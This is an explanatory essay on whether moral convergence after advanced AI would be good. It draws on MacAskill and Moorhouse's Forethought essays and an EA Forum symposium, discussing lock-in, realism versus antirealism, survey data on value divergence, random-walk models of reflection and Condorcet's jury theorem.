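# Whether Moral Convergence in a Future Shaped by AI Would Be Good or Bad

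## What moral convergence means and why its value is disputed

Moral convergence is the movement of many people or groups towards the same moral views, whatever the cause and whether or not the views are right. Advanced AI could greatly increase convergence by giving everyone much better help with moral reasoning, or by giving a few people the means to impose their values on the rest. Moral philosophers and people who study the long-run future disagree about whether convergence is likely and whether it would be desirable.

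Moral convergence came up in a two-hour written discussion on 17 March 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, the host, Toby Tremlett (2025), asked whether we should expect worlds that converge on moral views to converge on bad ones. He called the thought vague, but suggested that belief systems that forbid rivals and recruit aggressively may outlast tolerant ones. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, replied that he hoped people would converge on good views. It is hard to say much more without first defining "converge".

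### What the word covers

William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford and a fellow of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, started the thread. He was fairly sceptical that people would converge after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), and he thought nobody should count on it. Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, found this hard to reconcile with the belief, often held alongside it, that value lock-in is likely. Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions have become permanent or nearly impossible to change. If one regime locked in its values, everybody under it might well end up agreeing. So anyone who thinks lock-in is likely, and who counts any general agreement as convergence, should think convergence is fairly likely too. Mogensen asked whether MacAskill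 meant only agreement that people reach by broadly rational processes.

MacAskill answered that he had been using the word as shorthand for "fully accurate, motivational convergence", meaning that people hold the correct moral views on everything that matters significantly and are motivated to act on them. This removes the puzzle, because a regime in which everyone shares the same mistaken views doesn't qualify.

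Mogensen distinguished between causes of agreement, whereas MacAskill distinguished between results, so MacAskill's definition doesn't quite answer Mogensen's question. Careful reasoners can all agree on something false if they start from the same bad premise. A population could also reach the correct view because a dictator who happened to hold it indoctrinated them. Under MacAskill's definition, the dictatorship qualifies, provided its people really care, and the careful reasoners don't. Mogensen's suggestion would include the careful reasoners and exclude the dictatorship. MacAskill's definition also excludes Tremlett's worry, since nobody can converge *accurately* on bad values. To leave room for that worry, "moral convergence" has to remain the broad term, with "accurate convergence" reserved for agreement on views that are correct on every question that matters greatly.

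By August 2025 MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse had changed the label to "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence", or WAM-convergence. This would occur if most people with power came to understand accurately what makes the future good and had a significant motive to pursue it. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they ask whether it would happen under reasonably good conditions. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed that something like it would. "Widespread" refers to the share of power, not the number of people, so a global dictatorship could in principle qualify if the dictator worked out what is valuable, came to care about it and brought it about. "Reasonably good conditions" means that no major obstacle stands in the way, such as an early lock-in that leaves later generations unable to reach a very good future. In Forethought's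 *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives a plainer definition that includes this condition: decision-makers avoid all major moral mistakes, want to act well, and are able to.

### Belief, motive and conduct

The "M" in the acronym is there because people can share a moral belief without sharing any motivation to act on it. Many people think they should give more to charity but don't. Philosophers disagree about how far belief and motivation can separate. Internalists about moral judgement hold that believing that stealing is wrong makes a person at least somewhat more averse to stealing. Externalists deny that this link is necessary, so on their view a whole society could come to hold the right moral beliefs and behave much as before.

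People can act the same way while holding different moral beliefs. A hedonist thinks that only good and bad experiences make a life go better or worse, while someone else may think that what matters is getting what one wants. Both will pay for a clinic, because good health helps people both have good experiences and get what they want. An observer who saw only their spending would think they had the same moral beliefs.

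The reverse failure is also possible. Forethought describes a future in which nearly everyone holds the same moral view and wants to act on it, but they never make a collective choice. Competition and selection instead produce an outcome that nobody intended.

One participant in the symposium, who posts as OscarD, distinguished people's gut intuitions from their all-things-considered beliefs. He imagined future people who respect one another's judgement so much that each defers to an annual survey of everyone's opinions on, say, how to value populations of different sizes. Their intuitions would still differ, so OscarD granted that this arguably isn't convergence, but he thought it enough if their all-things-considered beliefs, and therefore their actions, converged. That seems right for predicting what such people would do, though it leaves open whether the survey would be any good.

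### Lock-in, compromise and toleration

A future without much open moral conflict might not contain convergence at all.

Values are locked in when they can no longer change, whether or not everyone shares them. If settled star systems turn out to be easy to defend and nearly impossible to conquer, groups with opposed values could each hold their own stars for good, making their disagreement permanent. MacAskill named this defensive advantage as one of two routes to lock-in. The other is institutions that AGI enforces, perhaps under rulers whom it keeps alive indefinitely. He thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he added that he hadn't thought about it much and that a lot depends on what one means by the word.

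People can compromise without changing their values. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such bargains, between a minority who hold the right view and everybody else, are a more realistic way to reach a very good future than WAM-convergence. David Manheim made a similar point at the symposium, saying that a future people negotiate could contain a great deal of moral value even if their values never converged. Moorhouse and MacAskill caution, however, that bargaining also makes threats possible, and these could destroy much of the value that bargains create.

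Toleration requires less than a bargain, because nobody has to give anything in exchange. Tremlett noted that many religions have had little objection to their followers worshipping other gods too. A follower of such a religion can believe her neighbour's god is the lesser one and still leave the neighbour alone.

### What would make a shared view right

To say that people have converged on bad values, one needs some idea of what a correct value would be. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, so a whole civilisation can be wrong about ethics much as it can be wrong about the age of the Earth. Antirealists deny that such truths exist. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher and an antirealist, told the symposium that he saw no reason for people to converge on any particular view, except by coincidence or through mechanisms unrelated to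 moral truth.

An antirealist can still call a shared view a mistake, but must mean something different by the word. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another for a given person if and only if that person prefers it. "Accurate" convergence would then mean that society comes to share that person's present preferences, and since people's preferences conflict, society can't come to share everyone's. A more careful subjectivist appeals to idealised reflection, the process by which a person would revise their values given full information, sound reasoning and enough time. A society's values are then wrong, relative to that person, if they differ from what the person would endorse after such reflection. So Tremlett's question makes sense on either view. A realist can ask whether everyone might miss the truth, and a subjectivist of this kind can ask whether everyone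 might settle on something that he or she would reject on reflection.

A further distinction concerns what motivates people. Suppose that Alice spends her time helping the poor and believes that this is the best thing she could do. If she simply wants to help the poor, and would carry on even if she learned that something else was better, philosophers say that she wants the good *de re* ("of the thing itself"). If she wants to do whatever is best, and so would change course, she wants the good *de dicto* ("of what is said"). Forethought's WAM-convergence requires *de dicto* motivation. Societies with the two kinds of motivation would look the same as long as their shared moral beliefs were right, but if they discovered an error, only the *de dicto* society would change course. A civilisation that has barely begun to think about questions such as the moral status of digital minds should expect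 to find errors in its moral beliefs.

### Why near-agreement might not be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that a decent set of shared values probably wouldn't be enough to bring about a near-best future, which would make all this more important. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one that achieves at least half of that value. A future has less than half the value if a coin flip between the best feasible future and near-term extinction would be better than having that future for certain. They claim that, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those are, only a narrow range of the futures open to humanity is mostly great.

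One of their arguments is that a single moral error can cost most of the value at stake. Go back to the two people who both paid for the clinic. Give their descendants the power to design new kinds of mind, and the hedonist's may fill the galaxy with beings in constant bliss who have no autonomy and never grow. Anyone who thinks that a good life also needs knowledge and friendship will see almost everything of value missing. If only experience matters, on the other hand, a civilisation of rich, striving, sociable lives wastes most of what it has. Two societies could agree about health, peace and personal freedom, differ on this one point, and each regard the other's ideal as a near-total loss. (How large the loss is depends on how the various goods combine.)

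Their other argument starts from moral views on which value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. On these views, even an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are everywhere because designers aimed at flight. Convergence matters so much to the premise because a small target is unlikely to be hit unless somebody is aiming at it. MacAskill's personal estimate of the expected value of the future, given survival, was once under 1% of what it might be. He raised it to between 5% and 10% after working through the arguments about convergence and trade.

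The premise is contested, and MacAskill and finm (2025) say in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that it isn't intuitively obvious (finm is Moorhouse's username). They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy, free and at peace on a restored Earth or beyond it. They compare a guarantee of that world with a gamble that carries a 10% chance of the very best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. At the symposium five months earlier, MacAskill had sounded less settled. He thought it "wild" that a similar utopia, limited to the solar system, should hold less than one part in 10²² of all possible value merely because civilisation could affect about 10²² stars. He also found the alternatives really problematic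 and called the whole area a mess.

Someone who trusts the intuition can say that value has a ceiling, and that common-sense utopia already reaches most of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with a ceiling are demanding in some other way. For example, if goods and bads are totaled separately, putting a tiny share of resources to bad uses can spoil an otherwise excellent future. OscarD proposed a view that avoids some of this, on which value is average welfare multiplied by a function of population size that flattens out as the population grows. MacAskill agreed that it escapes one of the essay's objections, but thought it would probably make near-term extinction look good in expectation, which OscarD accepted as an important weakness. The essay's case therefore depends on ruling out alternatives, and it covers only moral views that can rank every pair of prospects and that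 obey the standard axioms of expected utility. A reader who would rather reject one of those axioms than give up the certain utopia has not yet been given a good reason to change their mind.

Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the same thread. If the future's value depends on getting a great many things right, people who fix one will still fail on the others. Most of what is worth working for would then lie in worlds where people systematically get things right through better reasoning and bargaining. MacAskill agreed that this would hold if the future's value depended on a hundred factors, but thought it might not if it depended on five. He accepted the point about convergence and had himself argued that worlds where people converge on the best views deserve extra weight.

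The model also leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical review of the Forethought essays, calls this a major mistake, since a civilisation that spread suffering wildlife across the universe, or gave digital beings no moral consideration, could easily do more harm than good. Moorhouse, answering questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, said that he and MacAskill had left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think them very unlikely or safe to ignore. He also warned against reading "a tiny fraction of the best" as "barren". A shared morality that missed nearly all of the attainable value might still give people lives far better than any today, with real joy and discovery.

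## Whether people who reflected carefully would come to agree

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that WAM-convergence is unlikely, even under reasonably good conditions. People who disagree with them can accept that humanity is divided now, but argue that this is because people lack facts, reason badly and have had little time to think, and that better-informed people with more time would come to agree. Nobody can survey those better-informed people, but existing surveys show which way values are moving.

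### What surveys show so far

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has collected views on religion, family, politics and morality from people in about a hundred countries. Forethought uses it to describe how values generally shift as countries industrialise and then move to knowledge-based economies. People move from "traditional" towards "secular-rational" values, and from "survival" values, which put security first, towards "self-expression". Most non-democracies now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

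In a footnote, Forethought admits that it isn't clear whether values are converging overall, and cites Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (*Nature Communications*, 2024). Jackson and Medvedev took 40 questions about values that appeared in all seven waves of the same survey, and used the answers of 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part at least twice between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they measured how far apart the countries' average answers were (their standard deviation). This spread tended to grow over time for 27 of the 40 questions. Between the first wave and the last, it grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% for whether euthanasia is justifiable, and 42% for whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an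 important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Countries can all shift towards self-expression and still grow further apart, at least for a while, if some shift faster than others. Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per head between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened from 0.20 to 0.30. If Hong Kong is following the same path more slowly, the gap will eventually close, because Canada's average can't go much higher. Different speeds can't explain all of the growing spread, though, because acceptance of self-expression values stayed roughly flat across Asia and Africa, and Pakistan moved the other way on obedience.

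Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries have grown more alike. Most of the worldwide divergence happened in the earlier waves, and the spread on the most divisive questions levelled off in the last three. The data stop in 2022, so they don't show whether that spread has since begun to shrink. The study's forty questions also cover only a small part of what people value. Forethought, which had not vetted the study, warns that results like these depend on which values are counted and how much weight each gets.

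None of this is strong evidence about the effects of reflection, since people answer a survey with whatever views they have that day. Even a clear trend might stop once its cause disappears. If liberal values spread because they help industrial economies grow, for example, they may stop spreading when human labour no longer has economic value. The case for convergence therefore has to rest on how reflection would affect people's views.

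### The case for expecting agreement

Many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia because one expects relatives to pressure old people and the other expects safeguards to work. Good enough evidence would settle that factual question. Some views also lose support over time, because people who pay attention tend to abandon policies that fail.

Consistency rules out other views. The online essay *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* gives an example from ancient Chinese philosophy. Mencius held that people are good by nature, while Xunzi, a fellow Confucian, held that they are bad. On the essay's reading of Xunzi, a Confucian can't comfortably agree with Mencius, because Confucianism uses rites to move people away from their natural tendencies. If those tendencies were good, the rites would make people worse. It is therefore hard to defend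 the view that people are good and rites are useful, or that people are bad and rites are needless.

Agreeing on the facts and reasoning consistently would probably remove a lot of disagreement, but not necessarily all of it. Two people could agree on exactly how many patients would come under pressure and how many would escape a painful death, and still disagree about whether the trade-off was worth it. In a starker example from the same essay, someone who cares only about minimising suffering may conclude that the universe would be best with no life in it, while someone who thinks life's joys outweigh its sorrows will want a great deal of happy life. Both positions look consistent, and neither rests on an obvious factual mistake.

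AI might also help people reason better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. Forethought accepts that AI will very likely become better at ethical reasoning than any human. Each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. An adviser this capable could point out every mistake that its user would recognise once it was explained. But people who make no mistakes can still disagree because they start from different intuitions and trust different ways of revising them, and the adviser could not settle that disagreement by pointing out errors.

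People may not want this kind of advice. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to carry it out. Similarly, a religious believer could ask an AI to reflect at enormous length while taking the core of the faith for granted. Others might hear the conclusion and ignore it. Suppose you suspect that, after ages of reflection, you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy them a birthday present. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that arguments which take superhuman reflection to discover may be impossible to get across, and compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the priest gets one conversation, whereas somebody with a patient AI adviser could have decades. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that things are less clear if the adviser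 has time to go through the arguments, but they still expect many people to remain unmoved.

Another reason for optimism is that abundance makes altruism cheaper. Forethought sets this out with a simple utility function. Write *x* for what a woman spends on herself and *y* for what she spends on others, and let

U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where f rises ever more slowly as x grows. To take a concrete case, let f(x) = k ln x, with k equal to $1 million. An extra dollar spent on herself is then worth k/x to her, while an extra dollar spent on others is always worth 1. She therefore spends everything on herself until she reaches $1 million, and everything beyond that on others. On an income of $50,000 she gives nothing away, and on an income of $1 billion she gives away 99.9% of it, although her values are the same in both cases.

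The argument fails if people have selfish desires that don't run out. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want a bigger monument than a rival's. The giving of today's billionaires is weak evidence of such selfishness. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The evidence is weak because billionaires reinvest most of their income. Their giving may be 20% to 50% of what they actually spend, and one who was saving in order to give everything away at death would look ungenerous until then. OscarD argued in reply to Forethought that richer, happier people also have more time and emotional capacity to think about ethics, and that ending the worst childhood abuses would by itself prevent some very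 bad behaviour. Moorhouse partly agreed, but noted that thinking about ethics still competes with everything else the rich can do with their leisure. Even if everyone became generous, they could support different causes.

Finally, well-informed people might come to agree by deferring to one another. If two equally good doctors disagree about a scan, each should become less confident, and if they keep revising their opinions in light of each other's, they will probably end up close together. People could do the same with moral questions, but only if each regarded the other as equally reliable about morality. Someone who thinks that animal suffering matters enormously will tend to see indifference to it as a sign of bad judgement, and so will not defer to people who are indifferent. Antirealists face a further difficulty. If there are no moral facts to be reliable about, another person's conclusions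 matter to you only if they show what you would conclude yourself, or if you happen to care what that person thinks.

### Parfit and Smith on ideal agreement

The moral philosophers Derek Parfit and Michael Smith gave reasons for expecting agreement that have nothing to do with AI. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He thought that if people would still disagree deeply under these ideal conditions, it would be hard to maintain that they can recognise moral truths. He also argued that the best versions of three rival traditions (Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism) support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different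 sides.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith held that you have a reason to do something if a fully rational version of you would want you to do it. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent and justified set of desires. Smith claimed that when people talk about moral reasons, they presuppose that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, he thought, there would be no moral facts. He was hopeful that they would, because moral argument tends to produce agreement.

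Someone who expects rational people to go on disagreeing can accept everything Smith says about moral concepts and conclude that there are no moral facts. Parfit's claim applies only to people free of distorting influences. If we assume that everyone who still disagrees at the end is under such an influence, the claim becomes true by definition and predicts nothing. A believer in ideal agreement therefore needs a way to recognise distortion that doesn't depend on which view a person ends up holding.

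Even if Parfit was right, people's moral beliefs might not be similar enough for Forethought's purposes. His three traditions mostly tell people which acts are wrong. People could agree completely that they must not lie, steal or kill and still disagree about how to use a galaxy's resources.

### If there are moral truths

Moorhouse and MacAskill make their main case against convergence by considering realism and antirealism in turn. They think WAM-convergence is more likely if realism is true, because there would then be moral truths for everyone to discover. But moral truths that don't depend on what people want may require things that hardly anybody wants. The correct view might seem weird or even alien to most people, so they might not act on it.

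They give little argument for this strangeness, and many realists would dispute it. Parfit, for instance, relied on intuitions as evidence about moral truth. If the truth had no connection with anything people find plausible, it is hard to see how they could discover it. But a series of plausible steps can lead to a very strange conclusion. A person might accept that pleasure is good, that more of it is better and that it doesn't matter whose it is, and then have an argument for replacing humanity with vast numbers of blissful digital minds.

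If she accepts the conclusion, internalists say that she must be at least somewhat motivated to act on it. But the motive could be weak, and her wish to go on living could easily outweigh it. If internalists are right, people may also prefer not to hear the arguments, because being convinced could make them want to sacrifice their own interests. This is perhaps why people dislike lectures on how much they should give to charity. But people can only avoid arguments in this way if they suspect what the arguments will show, and avoiding them becomes harder once their neighbours and AI advisers have all accepted the conclusion.

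Externalists say that she could accept the conclusion and feel no motivation, but they needn't say that this would be common, because they deny only that the link between belief and motive is necessary. People who already want to do what is right, whatever that is, will still be motivated when they change their minds about what is right.

For an externalist, then, the answer depends on how many people have this *de dicto* desire. Philosophers have often criticized the desire as a kind of fetish, arguing that a good person cares directly about her friends, not about doing whatever happens to be right. Forethought replies that reaching a very good future may require some people to be motivated in this way, because so few possible futures are very good. On strong forms of realism, reflection itself might produce the desire in people who started without it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this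 possibility in a footnote but don't estimate how likely it is. It deserves more attention because it would directly answer their worry about motivation.

### If there are no moral truths

Antirealism removes much of the problem of motivation. If what is right for you is what you would want after idealised reflection, it is less likely to seem alien to you. But there is then less reason to expect different people to agree. They would agree if there were a single correct way to idealise a person's preferences, which is roughly what Smith hoped. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the idea of a single correct way fits badly with people's reasons for being subjectivists. Someone who doubts that there are objective moral facts seems to have little reason to believe in an objectively correct way of reflecting, or to follow it rather than the one they favour.

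Forethought argues that if people instead each reflect in their own way, they will not agree on everything, because ethics has too many "free parameters", or choices that neither the facts nor logic settles. People have to decide what makes a life go well, whether anything else matters, and how to trade one good off against another. If the value of a good levels off as there is more of it, they also have to decide exactly how fast. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory, and how far from their present values people are willing to end up.

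Two people could agree about far more than most people ever will and still disagree about which experiences to create. Suppose Ada and Ben are both classical utilitarians, so they agree that only pleasure and pain matter and that the best outcome has the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. They also agree about all the physics and neuroscience. Parfit observed that the pleasures of quenching a terrible thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy don't seem to share any distinctive quality. Advanced technology would add a huge range of experiences that nobody has ever had. Ada might favour serene contentment and Ben the thrill of discovery, and if antirealism is true, nothing in the experiences themselves makes either of them mistaken.

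How much this matters depends on how highly each rates the other's choice. Suppose Ada thinks Ben's favourite experience is only 1% as good as hers for the same resources, and he thinks the same of hers. If Ben controls everything, then in Ada's view the future achieves 1% of its potential value. If they split the resources equally, each gets 50.5% of the value they think possible, which just counts as a mostly-great future. But with a hundred equal factions who disagree this much, each gets only about 2%. If Ada instead rated Ben's favourite at 80%, she would lose only 20% by letting him control everything. Forethought relies on a claim from *No Easy Eutopia* that the vast majority of experiences achieve less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best. Someone who doubts that claim can accept everything about free parameters and still expect people to agree closely enough.

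Ada and Ben might try to settle the matter by asking minds that had tried both experiences, much as John Stuart Mill proposed for comparing pleasures. This works only if the judges agree, and a civilisation that can design minds could design judges who prefer either experience. A related suggestion is to create whichever mental states most strongly attract the minds that have them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this interesting but point out that many people value experiences they don't feel drawn to, such as leaving their comfort zone, and that some value things others find aversive, such as hard exercise and sad films. An experience could also make a person intensely crave more of it even if they didn't think it was any good.

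Some readers of their drafts replied differently, saying they expected that, after reflection, they would want other people's wishes to be fulfilled, especially those of people who are now similar to them. If many people came to care about each other's wishes, their values would partly converge even without any moral truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this would be a reason to expect convergence. But they compare its supporters to a six-year-old who is sure that he and a classmate will be best friends forever, because by the end of their reflections, both the supporters and the people now similar to them will have changed beyond recognition.

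People could also agree on a procedure before they reflect. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note in another footnote, nobody yet knows what they would value after long reflection, so everyone is behind something like a veil of ignorance. Ada and Ben might readily agree today to share resources among whatever experiences they end up favouring. Once they know which experiences they favour, the one with more power has less reason to agree. This would be a compromise and not convergence, but it makes the remaining disagreement less harmful.

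### Reflection as a random walk

Forethought argues that present agreement is poor evidence of future agreement, and compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set off from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way each of them goes, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. On this view, people seem to agree now because nobody has reflected very much yet.

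Forethought describes the image mathematically, in a footnote, as Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk. Suppose everyone starts at the same point, and each unit of reflection moves a person one unit in a random direction. Because the steps are independent, the average *squared* distance from the start grows by 1 with each step. After n steps, a typical person is about √n units from the start, and two people are typically about √(2n) units apart. These distances are about 10 and 14 units after 100 steps, and about 100 and 141 after 10,000.

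Moorhouse and MacAskill put their walkers on a flat surface, and OscarD objected in the comments that the choice of two dimensions was unmotivated. Moorhouse agreed that he had picked two to suit the diagram, and added that people diverge faster with more dimensions. That is true if each new moral question gives people another direction to move in, but if every step has the same total length, the number of dimensions makes no difference to these figures.

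The result is very different if something pulls people towards a common point. Suppose that at each step a person first closes 10% of the distance to that point and then moves one unit at random. If v is the average squared distance from the point, each step changes it to 0.81v + 1. It settles where v = 0.81v + 1, which gives v = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. A typical person therefore stays about 2.3 units from the point, and two people stay about 3.2 units apart, however long they reflect. Where they started soon stops mattering, since 50 steps shrink a starting distance of 100 units to about half a unit. Even a pull of 1% would keep people within about 7 units of the point on average.

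It matters what the pull is towards. The table gives typical distances for a group of 100 people who all start at the same place, which is the fixed point if there is one.

| How people reflect | Between two people after 100 steps | Between two people after 10,000 steps | From the start to the group's average after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 14 | 141 | 10 |
| Mostly following the same arguments (steps with a correlation of 0.9) | 4.5 | 45 | 95 |
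| Closing 10% of the distance to the group's average | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Closing 10% of the distance to a fixed point | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

People who read the same arguments still drift apart, though more slowly, while the group as a whole moves a long way. People who defer to one another stay as close together as people drawn to a fixed point, so measuring only disagreement wouldn't distinguish the two groups. But the shared view of those who defer wanders, because they are following one another and nothing holds the group in place. Deference alone can therefore produce agreement without making the agreed view correct. A fixed point needn't be correct either, since it could be a simple and appealing mistake.

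A pull of this strength might also leave people too far from the truth. In the two-dimensional version with a 10% pull, only about one person in six is within one unit of the point at any given time. If a mostly-great future requires people to be that close, most of them are too far away, even though the truth pulls on everyone.

The random walk assumes that there is no pull, so it can't show that there is none. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes a spectrum of what could happen when people reformulate their values in new terms. At the "moral anti-realism" end, very similar values end up far apart because the outcome is sensitive to small initial differences. At the "moral realism" end, very different values come together, perhaps because they turn out to refer to different aspects of the same thing. Some AI safety researchers appear to expect something near the moral realism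 end. According to *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, they regularly say that it shouldn't matter who does the work if it is done correctly, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well".

OscarD suggested that a minority could pull people's ethics towards the truth. Most people, he said, will go along with whatever ethics polite society requires, but a few actively look for what is good and influence the rest over many generations. Even a weak pull would eventually outweigh random changes in people's views if it were steady. For example, if people drift a tenth of a unit towards the truth with each step, the drift and the random scatter are both 10 units after 100 steps, but after 10,000 steps the drift is 1,000 units and the scatter only 100.

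Moorhouse replied in the comments on Forethought that this works if better views are also, on average, more persuasive, and that bad views might spread more easily even among people who reason very well. OscarD conceded that persuasiveness and truth are different, but thought the seekers would still push somewhat towards the truth if the two were unrelated. He thought the plan would fail only if true views were systematically *less* persuasive, which he considered unlikely unless the truth is very convoluted. In that case, a simpler view might win and still be a close approximation. That is little reassurance if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that a single error can lose most of the value at stake.

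### Would humans agree only with other humans?

Forethought ends its discussion by comparing three scenarios. In the first, beings with different preferences hardly ever converge on accurate, motivating views, even in good conditions. In the second, humans generally converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs. In the third, a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the human-only view is less likely than either extreme, though many people hold it and it sounds like a sensible middle position. If the target is very small, what humans have in common isn't specific enough to lead them all to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Something in the world itself would have to lead people to the same view. Perhaps the arguments for the correct view are much stronger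 than the arguments for its rivals, or perhaps having a good experience inclines anyone who has it to believe that it is good. But either of these should also influence aliens and AIs, so convergence would be broad. Without any such influence, humans wouldn't converge even with each other.

They recommend acting mostly as if convergence would be broad, because more is at stake in that case. They imagine someone who holds a billionth of the power in a world without convergence. The future there is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if that person were in complete control. By seeking power for a lifetime, the person might increase their power a hundredfold and raise the future's value to a millionth of that value, a gain of about one part in a million. If convergence is broad, the future is already worth much more, and they think someone who spent a lifetime improving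 it could achieve a larger gain. MacAskill adds, as a more personal reason, that he expects to care more about the cosmic future if convergence is broad, though neither reason makes broad convergence more probable.

The argument against the human-only view depends on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Someone who thinks that a common-sense utopia already achieves most of it can expect nearly all humans to agree on something like that utopia, while aliens with different needs want something else, because shared human preferences wouldn't have to single out a very specific future.

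Human biology might also limit moral divergence more than the argument allows. People have similar brains and emotional needs, and while that remains true, their values can't diverge without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that advanced technology would let people leave these limits behind, with some staying human while others upload themselves and take many different forms. But people could decide not to. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse later described a "humanity forever" outlook, which holds that a great future must remain recognisably human in its values. If most people held this outlook, they would never face many of the free parameters that divide Ada and Ben, because they would refuse to create the minds those parameters concern. They would first have to agree on staying human, though, and Moorhouse contrasted them with people who think a great future must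 be radically different from humanity today.

There could also be several points that pull people in, each with its own basin (the range of starting positions from which reflection leads there). Humans would then converge if they all started in the same basin, while some aliens might start in another. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave this possibility out because they consider only one universal pull or none. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* suggests that American and Chinese society might both build AIs that develop towards the same final morality, while Nazi society would have built one that developed towards a different one. In that case, whether American or Chinese society built its AIs first would make no difference to the deep future. But the essay guesses that present-day humanity is close to the boundaries between basins, so fairly small differences in how wise people are now could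 decide where they end up.

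## How agreement through reasons differs from agreement through pressure

If people one day come to agree about morality, how reassuring that is will depend on how they came to agree. They might each have worked through the arguments and reached the same conclusion. Or they might hold the view because other people reward them for holding it, punish them for rejecting it, or all seem to hold it already. Most real agreements result partly from reasons and partly from pressure.

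Agreement through reasons has three advantages. First, it is evidence that the view is right, which agreement through pressure usually isn't. Agreement supports a view only to the extent that the process behind it would have led people to a different belief had the truth been different. Second, agreement through reasons should survive the end of any pressure, because the reasons will still be there. Third, people under pressure keep their objections to themselves, and some of those objections might have shown everyone else that the view was mistaken.

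A view can still be true if force helped to spread it. People with power spread whatever they happen to believe, and some of those beliefs are true. A government could, for example, compel every school to teach that the Earth goes round the Sun.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose 101 judges vote on a question with two possible answers. Each has a 60% chance of being right, and whether one judge is right makes no difference to the others' chances. The probability that most of them are right is

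Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98.

On average about 61 judges get the answer right. That number typically varies by about five either way, so it rarely falls below 51.

If a hundred judges all copy one colleague who is right 60% of the time, their unanimous vote looks more impressive than a split one, but it is still right only 60% of the time. Voting independently doesn't help if the judges are bad at the task. When each of the 101 judges is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Likewise, a group of people who think for themselves but share a prejudice will almost always get the answer wrong.

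Even a little copying can make a majority much less reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise judges independently. If one of the same 101 judges is the leader and each of the others copies the leader 10% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they copy 20% of the time, the figure drops to about 72%, and if they copy half the time, the majority does no better than the leader alone. At 20%, a mistake by the leader lowers each other judge's chance of being right from 60% to 48%, so the majority is usually wrong too.

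A secret ballot prevents copying, but people can still make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence or learned the same concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Condorcet's jury theorem that allows for this, in which even an enormous crowd can't be more reliable than its shared evidence. If that evidence points to the right answer on 70% of questions and misleads people on the rest, a large crowd will be right about 70% of the time. A billion people who all grew up with the same scripture, or who all consult the same AI system, might therefore judge little better than a few people would.

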